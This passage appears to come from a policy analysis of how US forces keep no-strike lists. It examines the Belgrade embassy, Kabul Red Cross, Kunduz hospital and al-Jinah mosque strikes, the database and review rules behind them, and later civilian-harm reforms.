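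One CIA officer nearly uncovered the mistake. His normal duties did not involve targeting, and he learned of the proposal by chance. He remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the location in the package. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that tended to confirm his doubt. He did not know that the building was already on the target list, and he left for two days of training without passing the new information on.

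When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned the strike was set for that night. He could not reach his first contact in Naples, and a second officer there told him the aircraft was already on its way. Tenet said the officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Nobody on either end suspected that the building was an embassy or took the matter to a senior commander.

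The *New York Times* account, as FAIR relays it, starts earlier, with a call to an official at the mapping agency eight days before the strike. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the doubter and the analyst who had proposed the target. The official later supplied six more images, which convinced the doubter that the building was not the directorate.

Officers at headquarters had the authority to stop a strike and had done so several times in the campaign when late information conflicted with the guidance. But doubt about which office occupied a building did not seem like a reason to stop one. The committee's senior Democrat, Julian Dixon, told the hearing that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, this would not have shown that the system worked. He was right, because the officer's knowledge reached the targeting process only by luck.

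### Was it deliberate?

China did not accept that the strike was a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that it updated its target databases often and kept them separate from its no-hit list, and that it was "inconceivable" that the review had failed at every stage. The ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) added that the embassy had unmistakable symbols, that US maps marked it clearly, and that it looked nothing like the directorate's building.

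Part of this was correct, as American officials admitted. Many of them knew where the embassy was, but the people who chose and reviewed the target did not ask them, and their knowledge was not in the databases. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that Tenet had listed the databases among his main concerns in a secret document of March 1999, two months before the bombing. This is evidence that the poor state of the databases was not an excuse invented afterwards.

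In October 1999 the London *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose. *Chinese embassy truth, 1st came the war, now winter* (Whitaker, 2000) reproduced the *Observer* article. The article's unnamed military and intelligence sources said NATO had detected the embassy relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army and had therefore removed it from a list of prohibited targets. A flight controller in Naples said a map of "non-targets" had shown the embassy at its correct address. If that is true, a central part of Tenet's account is false.

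NATO stood by its explanation, and the British government repeated in a written answer in Hansard (1999) that the bombing was "a tragic accident". William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence officer, had studied the bombing sites and was critical of other aspects of the air campaign. In Salon's *A “boneheaded” bombing* (2000), he said he thought the signals had come from the Hotel Yugoslavia across the street, where a Serbian paramilitary leader's commanders were believed to be working, and that the *Observer*'s sources had confused the two buildings. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of a deliberate act, though its foreign editor called the CIA's explanation "bizarre". FAIR objected that Arkin had spoken only to American air staff, while the officers who alleged a deliberate attack were mostly European.

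Pickering argued that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's help to end the war, and that some of the database errors dated from 1997, before anyone could have planned the strike. The old errors explain why the checks raised no alarm, but they do not show that the April mistake about the address was innocent. The doubting officer's calls are better evidence of an accident. The House committee interviewed him and the officers he had called, and although they remembered the wording differently, everyone had been discussing where the directorate was. They would have had little reason to discuss this if the task force knew that it was bombing an embassy, unless the plot was hidden from them too. An accident is the more likely explanation, though it rests mostly on the US government's own account.

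### Discipline and promised repairs

The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000) reported that in April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and gave administrative punishments to six others, including a senior officer and four managers. China's foreign ministry said Washington had told it that eight people were disciplined. A lawyer for one of those reprimanded called them scapegoats for a faulty system. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reported that Tenet praised an official who had raised early concerns about the target.

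A committee at the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against any criminal investigation of the NATO campaign, and the chief prosecutor accepted its advice, according to Amnesty International's response. On the embassy bombing, the committee reasoned that the aircrew had been given the wrong target and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. By that reasoning, an error in a shared record can leave nobody criminally responsible for the resulting deaths.

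Most of the promised fixes were meant to get better information into the databases. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up rapid procedures for urgent updates. Government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The United States would also ask other governments and interested organisations to help it find their facilities.

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre suggested in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that each target folder should describe how analysts had found the location, with higher standards for offices in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from the air. This would probably have helped, because a reviewer who read that somebody had guessed the location from street numbers elsewhere would have had reason to question it.

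Hamre also told the committee that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of more than 900 targets, because the embassy was the only known case of this failure. But he listed 30 instances of unintended damage, and in 14 of them investigators had not yet determined whether people or equipment were at fault. Wrong identifications are also easy to miss, and there might have been no inquiry if the officer's estimate had fallen on an empty office block.

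### The Red Cross warehouses in Kabul, 2001

Two years later, US forces twice bombed property of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had told them where it was. On 16 October 2001, early in the air campaign against the Taliban, a Navy F/A-18 dropped 1,000-pound bombs on an ICRC compound in Kabul. The bombs wounded a guard, destroyed a building full of blankets, tarpaulins and plastic sheeting, and set fire to another that held food. Every roof in the compound was marked with a large red cross on a white background, according to the press releases collected in the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Operation “Enduring Freedom”*.

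The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Inadvertently Strikes ICRC Warehouses* (2001) said the compound was one of a series of warehouses that US forces had targeted because the Taliban stored military equipment in them. Mail & Guardian's *US blows up Red Cross warehouse by mistake* (2001) reported that, according to the department, US forces had not known the ICRC was there. The ICRC said that after the strike it told the US authorities "once again" where its facilities were, which implies that it had done so before. Both statements could be true if the earlier notice reached an office in Washington but not the people who planned the strikes.

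That explanation could not account for a second attack ten days later. On 26 October, Kabul time, two F/A-18s and then two B-52 bombers dropped eight 2,000-pound bombs on the same complex. Three of the four remaining buildings caught fire. They held most of the food and blankets that the ICRC was distributing to some 55,000 disabled and other vulnerable people. The ICRC had also notified the US authorities of that distribution. Another F/A-18 aimed a bomb at the warehouses but hit a residential area about 700 feet to the south, apparently because the bomb's guidance failed. The ICRC's initial reports suggested that nobody in the compound was hurt.

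By then the US government had announced in a press release that the warehouses belonged to the ICRC. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said preliminary indications were of "a human error in the targeting process". It did not say whether somebody had failed to take the compound off the target list or had put it back on. Unlike in Belgrade, where the right address had never entered the databases, the government had received the correct information about Kabul at least once, but at least one target list did not change. The promise made after Belgrade to ask organisations where their buildings were would not have prevented this, because the ICRC had already provided that information.

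### What counted as an independent check

The Belgrade proposal had passed through three meetings at the CIA and reviews in Europe and at the Pentagon, but none of them added information about where the directorate was. Tenet said that the process had left the military open to "a single point of data base failure". Reviewers who read the same entry will miss the same error, so adding more of them gives little extra protection. A check is independent only if it uses a source other than the record being tested. In Belgrade, that source could have been a phone book or a diplomat who had been to dinner at the embassy. In Kabul, reviewers could have checked the roofs of the buildings.

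Tenet wanted to require the CIA station chief, the defence attaché and others who knew a city to review and sign the target package before any strike there. Hamre agreed in principle but pointed out that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 war against Iraq, and that nobody could arrange "eyes on absolutely every target" in a war of that size. Congressman Tim Roemer then asked whether people with local knowledge should at least help compile the no-strike list, and both men said yes.

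## How the United States builds and maintains its no-strike list, 2009 to 2025

By 2009 the US military had detailed written rules for collecting the kind of local knowledge that Roemer had asked about. The rules are in instruction CJCSI 3160.01, which covers both the no-strike list and how to estimate collateral damage. The public versions are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and its 2015 revision, version B. No other state's procedure is as well documented in public.

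Version B is probably no longer in force, because later military publications cite a version C from 2018. The text of version C is restricted, so the steps below follow the rules as they stood in 2015, with the 2009 wording where it differs. The lists themselves are secret, so outsiders cannot count the entries or check how old they are.

### Who owns the records

The regional combatant commands, which run US operations in each part of the world, are responsible for the list. Each regional commander approves the list for that region and should appoint a single no-strike coordinator to manage it. The command must keep a list for every country for which it has a war plan or similar orders. It can also compile lists for other countries, but in 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff cautioned that the database might hold less detail on countries that were not an intelligence priority. The command may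 therefore have less detailed records at the start of a war it had not planned for.

Most of the data belongs to agencies outside the commands. The Operational Environment Analysis Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the records of schools and of diplomatic, religious, cultural, historical, water and humanitarian sites, and the DIA's National Center for Medical Intelligence maintains those of health facilities. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the mapping agency in the Belgrade case, supplies images and building outlines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the population-density tables that analysts use to estimate casualties. The State Department and coalition partners "should" report where they operate, but the instruction does not bind them.

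The 2015 version requires no-strike lists to reside in MIDB, the same database that holds potential targets. After Belgrade, Pickering had told the Chinese government that the target and "no-hit" databases were not independent of each other, and the later rules did not separate them. There are good practical reasons to use one database, since a correction reaches everybody and staff can compare protected sites with targets without translating between two systems. But one wrong entry can then both make a building a candidate for attack and keep it off the no-strike list. A separate database would not necessarily be better, because somebody would also have to keep it up to date.

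### From nomination to category code

An entry starts when somebody identifies a site and nominates it. This can be an intelligence analyst, a military unit, an ally or another government department. The nomination should give

- the date, the country and the name of the site;
- its coordinates, how accurate they are and the outline of its perimeter;
- the number of people who work there and their schedules, if known.

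The Joint Chiefs also ask how long the occupants expect to stay, which would help with a clinic in rented rooms or a temporary camp. In 2009 they said street addresses and general descriptions were "of little use" for defining a site. People without access to the database can pass their information to the coordinator, and the commands should expect some of it to arrive by fax, telephone, email or personal visit.

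Most people who notice an error cannot correct it themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a companion instruction, allows only "responsible producers", offices with recognised expertise in a subject, to create, change or delete records in the controlled part of MIDB. Other users with the right permissions can build records in less controlled parts of the database, or send the responsible producer a nomination or a change request. This protects good entries from careless edits, but corrections have to wait for the office that owns the record. If no one submits an observation as a change request, it may never enter the record, as happened with an analyst's unlinked 2019 note in the Minab case.

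Each site also gets a category code, a five-digit number that identifies its function. The code for a hospital is 43410, for a primary or secondary school 49610, for a mosque 77612 and for an embassy 77810. The codes for protected sites fall into two categories by sensitivity.

| | Types of site in the 2015 version |
|---|---|
| Category I (more sensitive) | Diplomatic sites; religious, cultural and historical sites; international and aid organisations; medical facilities, including military ones; schools and universities; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; plants that could release toxic substances; dams and dikes; facilities for human space flight |
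| Category II (less sensitive) | Civilian housing, including family housing on military property; meeting places such as stadiums, theatres and markets; public utilities and services; food processing and storage |

The coordinator can draft a country's list by searching MIDB for a core set of codes, mostly from Category I. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result "rudimentary", and each command can add codes to suit the operation. This search would find the Red Cross warehouses in Kabul if someone had coded them as property of a non-governmental organisation, but it would miss a public bomb shelter such as the one at Amiriyah, because civil-defence shelters have a Category II code outside the core set. Analysts should still count such a shelter when they estimate the damage from a strike on a nearby target.

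The first draft of the list therefore comes from a search by function. If the only record of a school has the code for a barracks, the search will miss the school, however carefully staff carry out the later steps. As a partial safeguard, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2009 placed buildings of unknown function in Category II. The 2015 categories omit them, although analysts must still count almost any habitable building near a target. Neither rule helps when the database lists the wrong function.

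Analysts must record a protected site inside a military base as a separate facility, with its own outline and code, and must assume that its function is protected unless they have confirmed otherwise. The base then goes on the target list and the protected site on the no-strike list. The two may share an identification number, with only the code, a suffix and usually the name distinguishing them. This rule is sensible for a clinic or a school in a garrison, but the presumption applies only to sites that somebody has already recognised as protected. It does not cover a former barracks that became a school if its record was never updated.

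Analysts cannot describe every site at once, so the instruction sets an order. If a target list exists, they first look for protected sites around those targets. Otherwise the command may concentrate on areas where it expects to fight or search. Failing that, it sets geographic priorities, with cities ranked in six tiers from the national capital, through regional capitals and large cities, to places with fewer than 20,000 people. In 2009 the instruction also ranked the core codes. Diplomatic sites came first and civilian schools sixth, behind religious sites and three kinds of medical site. The instruction gives no reason for putting embassies first, but it may have been the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

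### Coordinates good enough to aim by

Protected sites need the same accuracy in location and outline as military targets, under both versions. The reason is partly technical. Software for estimating collateral damage measures how far a weapon's effects will reach and looks for protected sites within that area, so a hospital plotted in the wrong street may seem to be safe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the sources of coordinates by accuracy:

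1. a military database of stereo images, in which pairs of pictures taken from different angles let an analyst measure position precisely;
2. a position calculated from several satellite images, whether from government or commercial sources;
3. single images that technicians have corrected for terrain and camera angle;
4. a standard set of corrected images, first at one-metre resolution and then at five or ten metres;
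5. government satellite images without the same geographic control, together with a rapid positioning tool.

The five- and ten-metre images and the last source are not accurate enough for the automated tools. The list of sources does not include street maps or anything like the estimate from house numbers that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy. Each entry in a finished no-strike list must also show how analysts derived its coordinates, much as Hamre had suggested for target folders in 1999.

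That requirement covers a site's location. At minimum, the list gives the country, the identification number and any suffix, the record's status, the category code, the name, the coordinates and the method used to obtain them. The minimum does not include the date when someone last confirmed the site's function, or the source for it. Nominations are dated, and the underlying record may hold more, but a planner looking only at those columns could learn that a building's coordinates came from excellent stereo images but not that nobody had checked its use for eight years.

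### Checks without a fixed interval

DIA supervises the offices that approve nominations, and it checks the entries for errors. Under both versions, these include coordinates that mark only the centre of a city, wrong codes, and numbers attached to the wrong names. They also include places listed under several numbers or names, such as a railway shed that appears once as a depot and once as a clinic. The 2009 version adds single numbers that carry more than one code. The regional command should make similar checks. It must also compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes, to make sure no site is on both.

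These comparisons can catch contradictions between records but not a consistent error, such as a school that appears in the database only as a barracks. To find that kind of error, somebody has to look at the place itself or ask a person who knows it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the commands that they "must reach out" to allies, the host nation and other government agencies for information, but this requirement is hard to enforce, and the commands are unlikely to contact a hostile government.

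If an unverified site is at risk, a command may add it to the no-strike list and confirm the details afterwards. Listing the site first is the right order because a false entry can be removed later.

The rules on how often to repeat the checks are loose. In 2009 the commands had to update their lists "no less than once annually". The corresponding part of the 2015 version drops the annual minimum and leaves "frequent and routine reviews" to the coordinator. Both versions allow a review to cover only additions and deletions, on the grounds that staff have already verified the original entries. This saves a great deal of work, but an entry could pass through several reviews without anyone looking at it again. The 2015 no-strike procedure does not set even the three-to-five-year interval that Woodcock and Dorsey cite for revalidating targets.

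The only firm age limit applies to imagery. Before a strike, commands should make sure that the images used for a collateral-damage estimate are no more than 90 days old. The commander of the operation can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected sites nearby, but a lack of reported change is weak evidence when nobody has taken a new picture. A footnote states that these limits do not imply any "refresh" standard for intelligence databases. An analyst may therefore have a three-month-old image of the target area and a ten-year-old description of the target. A careful analyst might notice that the two do not match, but the image is used, as in Belgrade, to find what stands around the target.

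### Approval and distribution

Before the regional commander approves the list, the command's staff should coordinate it with lawyers, civil-affairs officers, coalition liaisons and the group that connects the command with other government departments. Each command sets its own procedure. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged the commands to automate approval. The responsible officer's approval of the category codes and the search program counted as approval of the list and of each update the program produced. An automated list can include a new hospital as soon as it enters the database, without waiting for a signature, but the list can also take effect without anyone reading the names on it. The 2015 version of the guidance does not repeat the advice to automate.

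Every level of command receives the approved list, mainly through MIDB. Planners can display it as a layer on their operations maps, where nearby sites are easier to see than in a table. Units without a connection to the database, including many coalition forces, receive the list by email, web posting or military message. These copies do not update automatically, so a unit that follows the rules may still have an outdated list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to check every target against the latest list before an attack, and acknowledge that delays in distributing changes increase the risk of unintended damage.

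NATO also depends on a copy, an extract of MIDB. Allies may contribute local knowledge that the Americans lack. But where they rely on the extract, they inherit its mistakes, so their approval of a target is a weaker check than it appears.

### When a protected site becomes a target

If an armed group moves into a school, the command can change the site's status. Analysts create a second record with a "hostile" category code, while the original keeps its school code. The command then moves the site from the no-strike list to the joint target list or the restricted target list, and logs the time and the reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the change, unless a higher authority has decided otherwise.

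The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions to the order of these steps. Forces may attack before the lists change if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are under fire from the site. In 2009, a protected site lost its status only if the enemy had received notice. The 2015 version keeps the warning requirement only in a footnote about hospitals. The change brings the policy closer to the treaty rules on loss of protection, but it removes an extra safeguard for schools and places of worship.

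A site that serves both civilian and military purposes keeps its original code, and analysts add a remark that it is "dual-use". Civilians inside still count in the casualty estimate. The shelter at Amiriyah might have been such a site.

The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews of a site that has lost its protection. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original function after twelve months, commands should work with the analysts to remove the protected record from the database, "leaving only the lawful military target". The analysts should keep the removed record under review, but planners will no longer see it. If an armed group leaves a school after fourteen months and the pupils return, someone has to notice and restore the entry before planners can see it again.

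The section on changes of status covers only sites that lose protection, and sets out no procedure for a barracks that becomes a school. An analyst can nominate the building as a new protected site, and the comparison of lists should then expose the conflict. But a planner who wants to attack a school has a reason to seek the removal of its protection, while nobody in the targeting process has the same reason to nominate a former barracks. I think this is a more serious weakness in the written rules than any other, including the missing interval, because a fixed interval would at least have made somebody check for both gains and losses of protection.

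### An old database and a late replacement

These procedures depend on the database keeping up with demand. The fullest public account of its condition is *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. At that time, MIDB was more than 20 years old, could no longer meet demand and lacked the capacity for all the information its users needed. It relied heavily on manual updates and could not use machine learning. It also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, including the main set of US targeting tools.

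The auditors were examining the development of MIDB's replacement and did not test the accuracy of individual entries, so we cannot tell from their report how many entries for schools or hospitals were wrong. The report does help explain why the review rules were loose. Because the system was manual, a strict annual check of every entry would have needed far more analysts than could easily be spared.

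The replacement is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which DIA began to develop in 2018. It would take in much more data, including publicly available information, and automate much of the updating. The agency planned five modules and released the first, on infrastructure, in May 2020. In workshops, future users asked for a way to see how activity at a facility varies over time, to learn what is normal there. Such a tool could help find stale records. For example, if several hundred people arrive at a listed depot at eight each morning and leave at two, the site is probably not a depot. However, users made this request at the design stage, so it is little evidence of what the finished system can do.

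GAO also identified risks in MARS to the quality of records. DIA intended to let anyone in the defence intelligence agencies add or update a record, instead of only the responsible producers. This could speed up corrections, but it was unclear how DIA would check all the new records properly and promptly. The technology for automating data intake was immature, and analysts would need to be able to understand how the algorithms reached their results.

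Units in the field might also lack the bandwidth for a large web-based system, which could keep correct information from the people who fire. Many connected systems would need changes too, and the Joint Staff put the cost of modernising three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS at $155 million. GAO's only recommendation was a better plan for consulting users. It closed the recommendation after DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, according to GAO's later summary. The plan did not settle how DIA would check users' records.

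The completion date then slipped. In November 2023 DIA's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, said that MARS would reach initial capability in spring 2024 and full capability in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2023). By October 2024 the date for full operation had moved to 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. At that time users could reach MARS only at certain locations, which the agency would not name. Officials expected approval within weeks to run it on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, where many more people could use it. The head of the MARS programme office later said that it was on track for full capability in early 2026 and that MIDB would shut down after that, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*.

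It is not publicly clear whether MARS met that date. Zvezda's *CNN* (2026), an item in which a Russian state broadcaster relayed CNN's reporting on Minab that July, named both MIDB and MARS as systems used to plan targets. If this is right, the United States probably went to war with Iran in the middle of the changeover. DIA had decided against major upgrades to MIDB while it built MARS, so each year of delay prolonged dependence on a database that was not being modernised.

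Moving to MARS would not by itself correct an old entry either. If analysts copy a record across without checking it, any mistake in it will carry over, and users may trust the record more because the system is newer.

### The civilian-harm reforms and the cuts of 2025

While DIA was working on the database, the Pentagon began broader reforms to how it dealt with civilian harm. The immediate causes were a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and press investigations into earlier air strikes. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. That December Congress wrote the plan's main new institution, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law, and the centre opened in 2023. In December 2023 a Pentagon instruction made much of the plan standing policy.

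Two of the plan's eleven objectives directly concerned site records. One was to give commanders better knowledge of the "civilian environment", meaning the people in an area, the buildings and services they depend on, and how they live. A category code can identify a building as a market without showing that the market is crowded on Thursdays or that half the town gets its water from the pump behind it. The other objective was to reduce the misidentification of targets, partly by countering people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. This goes further than improving the no-strike list because staff are also asked to question the entry that made a building a target, which was no particular officer's job under the older rules.

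The reforms did not transfer the facility records from DIA to the new centre, and a specialist at a regional command who doubted an entry would still need the responsible producer to change it. The new staff had little time to establish themselves. In March 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the headquarters office for civilian harm, according to press reports at the time. The department could not formally abolish the centre without Congress, because the centre exists by statute, but it could remove most of the staff.

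Several accounts connect these cuts with the Minab strike. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), published in the Bosnian daily Dnevni avaz, listed haste, outdated systems and a reduced civilian-protection team as part of the background. The Pentagon and the regional command declined to comment to the press because the investigation was still open. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also pointed to staffing cuts. According to Zvezda, CNN's source described intelligence analysts as overloaded.

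These may be two separate shortages. Civilian-protection staff could have questioned a target or asked for a new image, while intelligence analysts had to keep the records current and answer the change requests. Restoring the centre would do little to clear a backlog at DIA, and hiring more DIA analysts would not replace an officer assigned to question the target list. The cuts make it more plausible that nobody caught the error, but a full staff might also have missed it.

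The reports also suggest that the databases contained a warning. According to Dnevni avaz, senior commanders knowingly disregarded alerts that the intelligence was out of date. If so, the people planning the strikes could see that the data was old, but the 2015 no-strike procedure has no step for holding back a strike because the target's record is overdue for review.

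## Kunduz and al-Jinah: listed sites that were struck, 2015 to 2017

A site correctly entered on the no-strike list can still be attacked, because the entry has no effect unless someone compares it with where a weapon is aimed. In October 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that had been on the list for almost a year. In March 2017 US aircraft bombed part of a mosque complex at al-Jinah, Syria, while sparing the older mosque about 15 metres away.

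### A hospital on the list

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) opened its trauma centre in Kunduz in August 2011. It was the only hospital of its kind in north-eastern Afghanistan and treated more than 22,000 people in 2014. US Central Command's no-strike database had included the centre since 28 October 2014, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the result of an inquiry led by Major General William Hickman.

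The entry gave the right location but listed the site as "KONDOZ HOSPITAL (KONDOZ) SPINZAR". An officer who searched for "MSF" or "trauma" might have missed it, and one who found it might have mistaken it for the separate Kunduz Provincial Hospital. A search by location would have avoided both problems.

Taliban forces captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day, MSF staff emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Defense Department, the US army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries, according to the internal review that MSF (2015) published that November. Both American recipients replied that they had passed the coordinates on. A UN official also sent them to the NATO mission. Hickman's team found that at least 35 people in the US and NATO commands had received the location by email before the attack.

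These emails informed people but did not change the list. MSF had sent the locations of four sites in the area, and only the trauma centre was already on the list. The other three were added on 23 October, almost three weeks after the attack, although US rules allowed a command to list a threatened site first and verify it later.

US special forces submitted two plans for retaking the city, on 29 and 30 September, and military lawyers reviewed both. Nobody consulted the no-strike list, which included the hospital, because the approval process did not require it. The soldiers had never been inside the city and began with a single 1:50,000 map. Their headquarters gave the ground commander the hospital's location by voice, and he later acknowledged that he might have received the coordinates during the fighting.

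### The aircraft that took off without the list

On the evening of 2 October, an AC-130U gunship took off from Bagram airfield to support these troops. The AC-130U is a converted transport plane that circles a target and fires guns from its side. The crew left 69 minutes early because the troops were under attack and the aircraft protecting them had used all its ammunition, so they missed the usual briefing and had no charts of protected sites. The aircraft's guidance systems also lacked the no-strike data for Kunduz. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* attributed this to the short notice as well.

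At 6.47 pm an officer at the headquarters that managed the aircraft emailed the crew a file showing the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the file arrived. Nobody at headquarters checked whether the crew had received it, and nobody read them the coordinates over the radio, which still worked. The crew did not ask for the list, though the investigators thought they should have.

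The early take-off is only a partial excuse. More than seven hours passed between the email and the first shot, and reading one set of coordinates aloud takes less than a minute. At least one crew member had also watched the compound on an earlier mission without learning that it was a hospital.

### Two compounds 400 metres apart

Afghan troops believed the Taliban held a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service, and were planning to seize it. The US ground commander's air controller, the soldier who directs aircraft by radio, gave the aircraft's crew the correct coordinates. But the aircraft had moved to a more distant orbit to avoid an anti-aircraft threat, and from there its camera pointed at an open field about 330 metres from the right building. The crew looked nearby for something that resembled the target and found a large walled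 compound, which was the hospital. An officer entered its position in the fire-control system.

The navigator told the controller about the mismatch and asked whether the large compound was the target. The controller said yes about 15 seconds later. Neither he nor the ground commander could see either compound, but they did not tell the crew this. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled it and that the men were therefore hostile.

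The crew then nearly discovered the mistake. After the aircraft returned to an orbit directly over the city, a sensor operator re-entered the original coordinates, and this time the camera moved to the intelligence compound. He told the others that he wanted to be sure they had the right place before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator, however, gave the controller the earlier result, that the coordinates led to an open field, and asked for a description instead.

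The controller told the crew that the Afghan troops, speaking through an interpreter, had described a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew trusted the description over the coordinates, and one of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the target. The coordinates were correct, unlike those that almost everyone had trusted in Belgrade.

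The ground commander authorised the attack shortly after 2 am. He said he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near its objective. The convoy was in fact about nine kilometres away by road, and the crew could see that nobody was attacking it. The investigators found his account implausible and concluded that he had wanted to weaken the target before the convoy arrived, which he had no authority to do.

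The hospital's markings did not alert the crew either. Staff had laid two MSF flags on the roof on 2 October, and the building was one of the few in the city with full electric light. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* noted that the building had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. Such a symbol might have prevented the attack, as Hickman's team thought, but US aircraft bombed the Red Cross compound in Kabul twice in 2001 even though every roof there had one.

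### The coordinates nobody plotted

From 1 am until 2.07 am, only the crew knew the exact position of the compound they were watching. The task force headquarters responsible for the ground troops thought the Afghan force was heading for a prison in the south of the city, and had sent a Predator drone to watch it.

At 2.07 the crew radioed the target's coordinates to the headquarters that managed the aircraft. They used the wrong radio procedure, and the officer on duty did not acknowledge the message, read the numbers back or plot them on a map. The first round hit at 2.08. Plotting the coordinates at once might not have prevented that round, but the firing continued for another half hour. The same headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft that evening, so its staff had both positions but did not compare them.

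An MSF representative in Kabul telephoned the task force headquarters at 2.19 to report that an air strike was hitting the hospital. Officers there called the aircraft, but they assumed the crew were attacking a different building, north of the hospital. They asked whether the firing had affected the hospital. The crew replied that all of it had fallen in and around "the T-shaped building", which was the hospital's main building.

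U.S. Forces-Afghanistan gave two times for when the task force understood what was happening, 2.25 in its findings and 2.33 in its narrative. The coordinates matched the hospital on the task force's electronic map. Its officers never ordered the crew to stop firing while they worked this out, and the ground commander's order to cease fire reached the aircraft only at 2.38, nineteen minutes after MSF's call. By then the crew had fired 211 rounds.

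MSF's staff remembered the attack lasting longer, for an hour or more, and at 2.56 its Kabul office was still texting the NATO mission, insisting that the strikes stop. The aircraft's recordings are probably better evidence of when it fired, although the building burned for hours. In either case, an officer who suspected a mistake could have suspended the attack before checking the map.

### Deaths, discipline and the war-crime dispute

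The US inquiry counted at least 30 deaths and 37 injuries. MSF (2016) later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. The US military relied mainly on MSF for its casualty figures and did not verify them independently.

U.S. Central Command announced in *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) that the inquiry had identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might deserve punishment. None faced criminal charges, but senior commanders suspended some of them, removed an officer from command, issued reprimands, and ordered counselling and retraining. Boards also reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification.

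The military accepted that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It denied that they had committed a war crime, arguing that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts" and that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. A critic quoted by PBS objected that armed groups "cannot escape their responsibilities" simply by ruling out an intention to hit a protected building.

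The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the law. MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have been "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy", but that MSF did not know why. The main building, at the coordinates MSF had supplied, took sustained fire, while the others in the compound suffered little damage. MSF also disclosed that two days before the attack, a US official in Washington had asked whether Taliban fighters were "holed up" there. About half of the 130 patients on 30 September were wounded Taliban fighters, whom the law protects while they are out of action.

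The accuracy of the fire shows that the crew meant to hit that building, but they call it a prison on the cockpit recordings, which is good evidence that they did not know it was a hospital. The inquiry also found no specific intelligence that the Taliban were using the hospital as a command post or a weapons store. A deliberate attack on a known hospital therefore seems unlikely, though MSF and the public had to rely on the military's heavily redacted report on its own conduct.

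If the attack was a mistake, the legal dispute is over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in a 2003 judgment on attacks against civilians in Sarajevo. The approved findings of the US inquiry give some support to a case based on recklessness. The inquiry found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander each had a duty to know that the compound was protected and the means to find out, and that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. But that violation does not prove recklessness, because a commander can wilfully exceed his authority by attacking a supposed Taliban position without being reckless about hitting a hospital.

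### The mosque complex at al-Jinah

On the evening of 16 March 2017, US aircraft attacked a building in al-Jinah, a village near Aleppo then held by Syrian rebels. The US military said al-Qaeda members were meeting inside the building. Local officials and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, said it was a mosque full of worshippers. The Observatory eventually counted 49 dead. A UN commission of inquiry later put the figure at 38, including five children.

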